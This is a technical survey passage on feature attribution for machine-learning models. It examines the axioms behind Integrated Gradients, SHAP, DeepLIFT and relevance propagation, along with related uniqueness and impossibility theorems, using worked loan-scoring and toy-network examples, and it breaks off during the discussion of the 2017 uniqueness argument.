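# Axioms and impossibility theorems for feature attribution

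## What feature attribution claims to tell and why axioms were proposed for it

Feature attribution is a set of techniques for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes a model and one input and returns a number for each feature of the input, representing that feature's contribution to the model's output. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the numbers as a heatmap. In a credit model, the features are entries on an application form. US lenders have a legal reason to care about attributions because they must give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal.

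Two of the best-known methods are Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Their advocates defend each with a proof that it is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms, which are properties any good attribution ought to have. Some such defence is necessary because the methods often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features.

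### The model, the baseline and the scores

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, gives a definition of attribution that fits most methods. The model is a function f that turns a list of features into a number. Given an input x whose output needs explaining and a second input x′, the baseline, for comparison, an attribution is a vector (φ₁, …, φₙ) in which φᵢ is the contribution of feature i to f(x).

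Take a lender whose model scores applicants on income and debt, both in thousands of dollars:

f(income, debt) = 50 + income − 2 × debt

The lender approves anyone with 80 points or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 gets 30 points, so the lender refuses the application. The baseline is an approved applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10, who gets 90 points. The difference between the two scores is −60. The attribution assigns −20 to income, which is 20 below the baseline at one point each, and −40 to debt, which is 20 above the baseline at two points each.

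The argument for using a baseline is that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, often without noticing, with what would have happened without that cause. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image to represent absence. Loans have no such natural baseline, since an income of zero is an extreme income rather than a missing one, and the choice of baseline changes the attributions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the official commentary on US credit rules as allowing a lender to find its reasons for a refusal by comparison with applicants who just passed or with the average of all applicants. If that overall average is an income of 40 and a debt of 20, the model gives it 50 points, and the refused applicant's income now scores zero while debt scores −20. Income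 is therefore no longer a reason for the refusal, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

A baseline can also be a distribution of inputs, such as the training data. Attribution then compares the model's output with its average output over that distribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses this more general definition.

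### Gradient times input

Each score in the loan example is a coefficient multiplied by a difference in value, and practitioners routinely inspect such products when they debug a linear model. A neural network has no fixed coefficients like these, but it has a gradient. A model's gradient at an input lists, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay constant. The loan model's gradient is (1, −2) at every input, while a network's gradient varies from input to input.

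Much of that variation comes from the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders between pieces.

Gradient times input replaces the coefficient with the gradient: φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, or (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ when the baseline is not zero. On a linear model the gradient is the coefficient, so the product is unchanged, and the choice of method hardly matters. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and three other methods coincide on linear models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) showed in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that all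 methods satisfying three of the usual axioms with a given baseline also agree on linear models.

When a model is nonlinear, multiplying each input's change by its slope generally gives attributions that don't sum to the change in output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm whose spending on an imported good is quantity times unit price times exchange rate. Quantity goes from 4 to 5, price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values attributes 18 to quantity, 82.5 to price and 30 to the exchange rate. These sum to 130.5, about 50% more than the actual increase.

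Other methods correct the total, but interactions between features are a harder problem. Suppose the lender deducts a further 20 points when income is low and debt is high. Fixing either one removes this penalty, so fixing both also recovers only 20 points, not 40. No two scores, one for income and one for debt, can match the separate effects and also add up to the combined effect. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that, for their five methods, the scores of every group of features add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly.

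### Three questions put to the same numbers

An attribution is faithful if its scores reflect what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, and a judge who reads such an explanation of a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than one who reads none. People also can't assess faithfulness just by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

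Users performing better with an explanation is little evidence that it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the explanations would look better when the answers were correct, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

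The definition of faithfulness leaves something open, however. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an attribution vector does not fix its own claim: the same numbers can serve as a forecast of how the output will move, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out a few important features. In practice users put at least three questions to the scores:

- How does the difference between the model's output and the baseline's output divide among the features?
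- What happens to the output if a feature changes a little?
- Does the model use the feature at all?

These questions have different answers if the loan model stops counting income above 60. The formula becomes f = 110 − ReLU(60 − income) − 2 × debt, which matches the old one up to that point. An applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 30 gets 50 points, against 90 for the baseline applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10. Debt accounts for the whole difference of −40, so income's share is zero. The slope for income is also zero, so a pay rise would not help. Yet the model does use income, because the same applicant with an income of 40 would get only 30 points. If the baseline's income is lowered to 40, income's share of the difference becomes +20, while the answers about a small change and about use stay the same.

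Even in a linear model, ranking features by slope can give a different order from ranking them by slope times input. Ancona and colleagues consider an investor who puts $100,000 in one investment and $1,000 in a second, and whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. The slopes show that the next dollar should go to the second investment, which returns far more per dollar. But the first investment produces $105,000 of the final $115,000, as multiplying each slope by the amount invested shows.

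In lending, the difference can affect which reasons a rejected applicant is given. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons in a refusal notice by their Shapley shares of the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can switch from reference to applicant. In an invented case from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The interacting pair get 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons omits both. This is a defensible way to divide the gap but poor guidance on what to fix, because correcting either omitted feature would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the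 listed ones. If the entry for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no prompt to check it.

Researchers also confuse the questions. In a study of clinical trial eligibility rules cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Shapley values divide a difference among features, but the researchers used them to decide whether a feature mattered at all.

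### Why testing gave way to axioms

Before 2017, researchers mostly tried to choose between attribution methods by experiment. One test scrambles the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the classifier's output falls. A large fall counts in the attribution's favour. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the scrambled image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output could fall for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the attribution lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But a classifier may also rely on the surroundings. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to an image of a cabbage butterfly, it also highlighted pixels on the leaf. If the leaf did influence the prediction, an accurate attribution would score lower on this test for including it.

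They reported that no test they could think of could distinguish a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving model, or either of these from artefacts of altering the data. The same problem arises with the loan model. If an attribution method attributes the score almost entirely to income where any loan officer would have pointed to debt, the method may be wrong, or it may be right about a model that has learned to neglect debt. Setting income to zero and finding that the score drops sharply doesn't settle the question. The lender may never have had an applicant with no income and that much debt, so the model's output for such an applicant may mean very little.

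So they stated in advance the properties any method must have, such as giving the same scores to two networks that compute the same function. The advantage, which Sarpong and Commey stress, is that one can prove whether a method has such a property, and the answer holds for every dataset. Nobody needs to know the correct scores beforehand. The failure of the tests is a reason to want another standard, but it isn't evidence that these particular properties make an attribution faithful. It also doesn't settle which of the users' questions a method with those properties would answer.

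Testing has not become much easier since. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, still gives the lack of ground-truth attributions as the reason most measures compare methods only roughly. Shanklin and colleagues show that three published measures of faithfulness can each reverse another's ranking of two explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the worry about unnatural inputs in its definition of faithfulness, counting an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of altering the input and the model's training covered alterations of that kind. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also start from the difficulty of testing, but they find the usual axioms too restrictive and keep only one of them.

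### The origin in cost sharing

The axioms come from economics and are older than neural networks. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide what a group of players earns together, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists the requirements that only his answer satisfies. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalled his 1962 suggestion that firms could read those requirements as accounting rules for assigning costs. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, and then in a 1974 book, extended the theory to games with a continuum of individually negligible players. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, used the extended theory to set telephone charges, which Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) identify as those of Cornell University. Sun and Sundararajan then replaced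 the customers with variables and the bill with a change in a function's value. Integrated Gradients is the Aumann–Shapley rule applied to a neural network.

Billera and colleagues needed rates that covered all the costs, so the shares had to add up to the bill. A model's prediction has no costs to recover, so the requirement that attribution scores add up needs its own justification.

### Uniqueness and impossibility

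Uniqueness theorems are one of the two kinds of theorem that dominate the debate over these methods. A uniqueness theorem states that only one method has certain properties. Sun and Sundararajan explain that such a result is appealing because it identifies a method to use. Sundararajan and colleagues base part of their case on a cost-sharing theorem from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). How much a uniqueness theorem matters in practice depends on whether the listed properties are worth having, which the proof assumes.

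An impossibility theorem states that no method of a certain kind can do a certain job. Bilodeau and colleagues consider methods whose scores add up to the output's difference from the baseline and which, when a model is a sum of one-feature models, score each feature from its own model alone. They prove that, for reasonably flexible models, no such method is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds when a feature changes. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, so the result applies to them. The properties are therefore compatible, although Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. A method can be the only one that satisfies its axioms and still not reliably show whether a higher income would help a loan applicant.

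## Sensitivity, completeness and implementation invariance

The argument for Integrated Gradients relies on five axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues treat two of them, sensitivity and implementation invariance, as fundamental because most earlier methods break one or the other. They use completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity to narrow down the remaining methods.

### Sensitivity

The sensitivity axiom concerns an input and a baseline that differ in exactly one feature. If the model's outputs for the two also differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The axiom excludes the plain gradient, as a function with a single feature shows:

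f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so x must get a non-zero score. But the function is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is zero, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. The loan model that stops counting income above 60 has the same shape.

Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two early techniques for drawing heatmaps, fail for a different reason. Both work backwards from the output and discard any negative signal at a ReLU. In the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), with x₁ fixed above 1, raising x₂ from zero steadily lowers the output until it reaches zero. But the signal reaching the ReLU around x₂ is always negative, so x₂ scores zero for every input. Methods that fit a simple model to the network's outputs near the input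 are not guaranteed to succeed either, since the output may be flat across the whole neighbourhood they sample.

Sensitivity is a weak requirement. A score of −5 for x would satisfy it in the example above, although the output went up. It also applies only when the input and baseline differ in exactly one feature. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), its output rises from 0 to 1. The gradient at (1, 1) is zero for both features, and setting either one back to 0 leaves the output at 1. Scores of zero for both would be clearly wrong, but they don't break the sensitivity axiom for this pair. A photograph and an all-black baseline differ in nearly every pixel, so attribution for images has to rely mostly on a stronger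 requirement.

### Completeness and the dummy axiom

Completeness is stronger. It requires the scores to sum to the difference in output:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

In the two-feature network, the scores must now sum to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check on a method's accounting. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the model's output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, rather than just to pick the top label.

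Completeness excludes gradient times input, whose total can be badly wrong even with one feature. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.01 at x = 10.01, but gradient times input gives x a score of 10.01. Completeness also excludes leave-one-out, which scores each feature by how much the output changes when that feature alone is removed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies leave-one-out to the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4). The output is 24, and setting any factor to zero makes it zero, so each feature scores 24 and the total is 72.

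Completeness constrains only the total of the scores, so a method could satisfy it while giving nonzero scores to features that have no effect on the model's output. The dummy axiom prevents this by requiring a score of zero for any feature that f does not depend on anywhere. For example, it rules out always dividing the total equally among all the entries on a loan application, since some entries may have no effect on f.

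The dummy axiom covers only features that have no effect anywhere. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x has no effect between 1.5 and 2.5, but it has an effect below 1, so the axiom doesn't apply. One might prefer a local version, which gives a score of zero to any feature with no effect in some neighbourhood of the input. At x = 2, this version would give x a score of 0, but completeness requires 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that the conflict arises for a neighbourhood of any fixed size. Zero is the right score for a user who wants to know what a small change would do, but a complete method can't give it here.

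Completeness needs a baseline. Suppose the scores had to sum to f(x) itself, and a model outputs 50 for every applicant. No feature has any effect, so the dummy axiom gives every feature a score of zero. The scores then sum to zero, not the required 50, so the two axioms contradict each other.

The contradiction matters in practice because most models contain constants, and a method without a baseline has to assign their contribution somewhere. One such method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced for image classifiers. It treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes this back through the network to the inputs. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the relevance in every layer sums to the output score. A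 common rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the unit's value.

The loan model, 50 + income − 2 × debt, shows the difficulty with this rule. For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30, the contributions are +40 from income, −60 from debt and +50 from the constant, which sum to an output of 30. If the rule leaves out the constant, the contributions sum to −20, and dividing 30 in proportion to them gives income −60 and debt +90. These attributions sum to 30, but both have the wrong sign. If the rule includes the constant, income gets +40 and debt −60, which is sensible, but these sum to −20 rather than 30. A baseline avoids the problem because subtracting the baseline's output from the applicant's cancels the constant.

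### Implementation invariance

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Implementation invariance requires a method to give such networks identical scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) formulates this as a requirement that attributions depend only on the mapping from inputs to outputs. Methods that use only a model's outputs or gradients, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, satisfy the axiom automatically. It excludes only methods that use the network's internal values.

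Sundararajan and colleagues argue for implementation invariance from the meaning of attribution. They take it to mean assigning credit for an output to input features, which doesn't involve how the network is built. They add that a network with more parameters than it needs may compute the same function with two different parameter settings. Training could end at either, depending on how it started, and they think the explanation shouldn't depend on which.

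The methods they had in mind are relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to get around zero gradients. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records how much each unit's value differs between the two. For each ReLU, it then divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input. This ratio, called the multiplier, is a slope over a finite step, so it can be non-zero even where the gradient is zero. To score a feature, DeepLIFT multiplies these slopes along each route from the feature to the output, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's change from the baseline.

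With ordinary derivatives, this procedure gives the same result whatever route the computation takes. If f depends on x through an intermediate quantity h, then df/dx = df/dh × dh/dx by the chain rule, whichever h the network uses. Shrikumar and colleagues have a "chain rule for multipliers" and prove that the contributions still sum to the change in output, but this does not make the individual scores independent of the route.

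Sundararajan and colleagues express the failure as an inequality between one finite ratio and the product of two. The inequality is misleading as written, because when one feature passes through one chain of units, the intermediate change cancels and the product equals the single ratio, provided that change isn't zero. The failure arises when several features meet in one unit. If x₁ and x₂ both change, the function's values at the two endpoints don't determine how much of the change in output belongs to each. DeepLIFT divides that change unit by unit, applying a single ratio to everything that enters a ReLU, so its attributions depend on which intermediate quantities the network computes.

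The appendix to the 2017 paper gives two networks that show this:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks are equivalent because the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal when x₁ is at least 1, and both networks output zero when x₁ is below 1. The table covers both networks from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 1).

| | Network f | Network g |
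|---|---|---|
| Inner ReLU for x₁ | 0 → 3 | 0 → 2 |
| Inner ReLU for x₂ | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Value entering the outer ReLU | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Output | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| DeepLIFT scores (x₁, x₂) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients scores (x₁, x₂) | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

In f, the value entering the outer ReLU increases by 2, but the first half of that increase is below zero and doesn't affect the output. DeepLIFT therefore halves both features' contributions, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inner ReLU for x₁ removes the part below zero before the two features are combined, so x₁'s contribution drops from 3 to 2 while x₂'s stays at −1.

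The flaw looks more serious than a dependence on wiring because it can also make DeepLIFT violate the dummy axiom. A single network that computes f − g always outputs zero, so the axiom requires both features to score zero. At this input, DeepLIFT gives them −0.5 and +0.5. These scores sum to zero, as completeness requires, but neither feature affects the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues report the same scores for relevance propagation as for DeepLIFT, (1.5, −0.5) on f and (2, −1) on g. The relevance propagation scores again depend on how the constants are treated, since they come from a rule that leaves the −1 out of the division. Ancona and colleagues analysed a version that includes the constants and proved it identical to gradient times input on ReLU networks. This version gives (3, −1) on both f and g, so invariance holds, but the scores sum to 2 when the output is 1.

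Multiplication causes similar trouble, and transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply internal values in every attention layer. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT loses completeness on ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). Using the ordinary derivative for the product, it gives each feature a score of 2 at (3, 1). The scores total 4, but the output rises only from 0 to 2. You and colleagues examined AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers that splits relevance equally between two factors. Its scores can depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, they are 6, 6 and 12 if the first two numbers are multiplied first, and 12, 6 and 6 if the last two are.

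They then tested two small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks have the same weights and differ only in the order in which they multiply three matrices. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while Integrated Gradients' scores matched perfectly.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) starts from an image classifier in which parts of the image have no connection to the output under study. The researchers inserted a layer with two units whose contributions cancel, which left the function unchanged. One version of relevance propagation follows only positive contributions, so it followed one unit and ignored the other. As a result, it assigned most of the relevance to the disconnected parts of the image.

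### What a score based on the function cannot report

That last result can also be read as a case against the axiom. The heatmap highlighted pixels that the output did not depend on, but the network did contain a unit that took those pixels as input. An engineer who plans to prune or retrain the network would want to know this, because removing one unit of the cancelling pair leaves the other active. Integrated Gradients gives the disconnected pixels zero until the engineer edits the network. Any method that satisfies implementation invariance must do the same, because it must give the same scores with or without the extra layer.

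*Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends implementation invariance by arguing that scores would otherwise encode unimportant aspects of a model's structure. Whether structure is important depends on what the user wants to know. It doesn't matter to a refused loan applicant, because either of two equivalent networks would have refused the loan, but it does matter to someone studying how the network reaches its decisions. Sundararajan and colleagues concede in their conclusion that they have not addressed the logic the network employs.

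A method that satisfies the axiom can also disagree with other reasonable measures. In the digit experiment of You and colleagues, Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. They also tested BERT, a transformer for text, on the sentiment dataset SST, where the correlation was −0.05 for Integrated Gradients and 0.52 for CP-LRP, a form of relevance propagation that treats the attention weights as constants. Leave-one-out is itself an imperfect measure, because it breaks completeness and masking a word can produce an unnatural sentence. Still, CP-LRP was much better here at showing what removing a word would do, even though it belongs to the family of methods that the axiom was meant to exclude.

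Implementation invariance also covers fewer cases than its motivation suggests. It applies only to networks that agree exactly on every input, and two training runs will rarely produce such a pair. If two networks' outputs agree only to the third decimal place, the axiom doesn't constrain their attribution scores.

### Linearity and the gaps between the axioms

Linearity concerns models built as weighted sums of other models:

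φ(a·f₁ + b·f₂) = a·φ(f₁) + b·φ(f₂)

Linearity requires that if a lender averages two scoring models, each feature's attribution in the combined model is the average of its attributions in the original two. This excludes heatmaps that show the absolute value of the gradient, because they are identical for a model and its negative, while linearity requires opposite signs. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the axiom only briefly, saying that attributions should preserve any linearity within the network. Without it, however, the other four axioms permit some very poor methods.

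Suppose a rule splits the difference between the output and the baseline output equally among the features that f depends on. The rule is complete because the shares sum to the difference, and it satisfies the dummy axiom because features that f ignores get nothing. It also satisfies sensitivity, because f depends on any feature that changes the output on its own, so that feature gets a share. It is implementation invariant because it uses only the function. Yet for 100a + b at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, it gives 50.5 to each feature. Linearity excludes this rule, because the whole output of 1 must go to a when the model is a alone, and to b when the model is b alone, so the scores for the weighted sum must be 100 and 1.

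Completeness does not by itself imply sensitivity, although the 2017 paper states that it does and Sarpong and Commey repeat this in their survey. The argument is that when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must account for the whole change in output. This assumes that the unchanged features score zero, which completeness doesn't require. For example, consider a rule that attributes the whole change to the first feature that f depends on. If f(a, b) = a + b, with baseline (0, 0) and input (0, 1), only b changes and the output rises by 1. The rule gives 1 to a and 0 to b, so it satisfies completeness but violates sensitivity.

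Linearity excludes that particular rule, but adding linearity doesn't repair the implication. For models with two features and baseline (0, 0), start with the rule "change a to its new value, then b, and credit each with the change it produces". Then add to a's score, and subtract from b's, the quantity

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

whatever input is being explained. The total stays the same. The added quantity is linear in f, and it is zero whenever f ignores one of the features, so the modified rule satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. For the model a × (1 − b) and the input (1, 0), a has changed and the output has risen from 0 to 1. The added quantity is −1, so a's score falls from 1 to 0 and b, which never moved, gets 1.

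Sarpong and Commey list the missing assumption as a separate SHAP axiom called missingness, which says that a feature at its baseline value scores zero. With missingness, completeness does imply sensitivity. Integrated Gradients satisfies missingness because it multiplies each score by the feature's distance from the baseline. It therefore satisfies sensitivity, though the reason given is incomplete.

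### How much the axioms fix

Taimeskhanov and Garreau make the opposite complaint, that the axioms leave too little freedom. If a model uses only feature j, the dummy axiom, which they call Sensitivity, requires every other feature to score zero. Completeness then assigns feature j the entire difference in output from the baseline. Together, the two axioms fix the scores of every one-feature function, however curved it is. For example, with a baseline of 0, the score for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 has to be 1.

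Linearity extends this to more complicated models. Near any chosen point x₀, a smooth function is a constant, plus one straight-line term per feature, plus a remainder due to curvature. The constant scores zero, and each straight-line term is a one-feature function whose score the axioms have already fixed. So for feature i,

φᵢ(f) = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + φᵢ(remainder)

The first part is the gradient times the difference between input and baseline. To limit the second part, the remainder, Taimeskhanov and Garreau add a continuity condition. If two models never differ by more than ε, their score vectors must differ by at most L × ε for some constant L. If there are d features, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the function's greatest curvature is M, then the remainder's score vector has length at most L × d × M / 2. When M is zero, the remainder's scores are all zero, which explains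 the agreement on linear models.

They suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as its tendency to act as an edge detector on images, may carry over to any method that satisfies the axioms. The bound gives this only limited support. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so the factor d/2 alone is about 75,000. They propose to extend the bound to ReLU networks by smoothing them, but a kink has no finite curvature, so M grows as the smoothed network approaches the real one and the bound becomes uninformative.

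The continuity condition also excludes Integrated Gradients when there are two or more features. The function 0.001 × sin(1000 × (a − b)) never exceeds 0.001 in size, but on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a equals b and the slopes stay at 1 and −1. Integrated Gradients therefore gives scores of 1 and −1 to a function that is almost zero everywhere. Replacing 1000 with a larger number can make the scores arbitrarily large, so no constant L satisfies the condition. Shapley values with a fixed baseline meet the condition because they average differences between outputs. On models with little curvature, Integrated Gradients still stays close to gradient times difference, simply because the gradient can't change much along the line.

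From these results, Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and the dummy axiom are "overly restrictive". They add that adjusting the axioms seems to make them inconsistent, and give three examples that each contradict the existing axioms: completeness without a baseline, the local dummy axiom, and a strong form of symmetry that gives interchangeable features equal scores even when their values differ. However, none of these simply loosens an axiom, and dropping an axiom can never create a contradiction. They in effect drop axioms themselves, keeping linearity and building a different kind of attribution on it.

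Their complaint is justified for readers who want to know the effect of small changes, since at x = 2 the axioms rule out the useful answer of zero. It is weaker for readers who want to divide up a difference in output, because they would want a one-feature model to credit its one feature anyway. The axioms also allow many ways of dividing credit between interacting features. For the product a × b at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, changing a first and then b gives a score of 0 to a and 1 to b. Changing b first reverses the scores, and averaging the two orders gives each feature one half. All three rules satisfy all five axioms, so Sundararajan and colleagues need a further axiom, symmetry, to prefer the equal split.

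## Integrated Gradients and the proofs that the axioms single it out

The basic axioms fix the scores of one-feature models but leave many ways to divide credit between features that interact. Integrated Gradients (IG) makes that division using the model's slopes at every point between the baseline and the input, whereas gradient times input uses only the slope at the input. The score of feature i is

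IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

As t rises from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along this line, and the formula multiplies this average by the feature's change from baseline to input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

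In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to approximately the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and to use more points if they don't.

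### Why the scores add up

Let h(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the model's output at point t on the line. By the chain rule,

h′(t) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives IG₁ + … + IGₙ. The two are equal, so IG satisfies completeness. This is a case of the fundamental theorem of calculus for line integrals, under which the integral of a function's gradient along any path equals the change in the function from the start of the path to its end.

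For the theorem, Sundararajan and colleagues require only that f be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions are too weak. Cantor's staircase meets them, but it rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero at almost every point, so IG would give a score of 0 to a rise of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input, which covers common networks. They also require f to be differentiable at almost every point of the line from the baseline to the input.

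This last condition fails for max(a, b) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has a kink wherever a equals b. The slopes don't exist anywhere on that line, so IG is undefined. Software will still return scores. It usually treats a ReLU's slope at zero as 0, so b gets the whole score if the network computes the maximum as ReLU(a − b) + b, and a gets it if the network computes ReLU(b − a) + a. The scores then depend on the implementation, which IG is supposed to prevent.

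One remedy is to replace each ReLU with a rounded version and then make the rounding sharper and sharper. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, proves that this gives the ordinary IG scores when almost all of the line avoids the kinks. The proof doesn't cover the diagonal of max(a, b), but there the rounded version gives each feature ½, which seems a sensible convention.

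### Other paths and other answers

The straight line is only one route from baseline to input. A path method uses some route γ(t), with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, and scores feature i by

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

Every path method satisfies completeness, by the same theorem as before. A method whose path doesn't depend on the model also satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance.

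Lerma and Lucas represent the scores for the product a × b as areas in a unit square. For a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the area under the path is a's score and the area above it is b's. The diagonal gives each ½. A path that changes a first and then b follows the bottom and right sides, so it leaves no area underneath and b gets the full score of 1.

The Shapley value is the average of the attributions over all paths that switch one feature at a time. It agrees with IG on a × b but not on a²b. IG follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both features equal t. For a²b, the slope for a is 2ab = 2t², which averages 2/3, and the slope for b is a² = t², which averages 1/3, so IG gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b. On the paths used by the Shapley value, the first feature to change has no effect because the other is still zero, and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature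 changes second on one of the two paths, so each gets ½.

More generally, IG divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For a¹⁰⁰b, it attributes 100/101 of the output to a, while the Shapley value still gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but whether it is depends on what the user wants to know. A 1% rise in a raises a²b by about 2%, and a 1% rise in b raises it by 1%, so IG's two-to-one split suits a user interested in small proportional changes. Setting either feature back to zero removes the whole output, which fits the equal split.

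IG and the Shapley value differ more sharply on min(a, b). Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two amounts, where a is the amount the applicant's income supports and b is the amount the collateral supports. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), a is smaller than b everywhere on the straight line between them except at the baseline. IG therefore gives 1 to income and 0 to collateral, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each. IG's zero is right in the sense that more collateral would not increase the loan, but withdrawing the collateral would reduce the loan to nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function and numbers, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

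### The 2017 argument and its first step

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for IG over the other path methods in two steps, both of which turned out to be wrong as stated. It first states that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, and cites Friedman's cost-sharing theorem as the proof. It then argues that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

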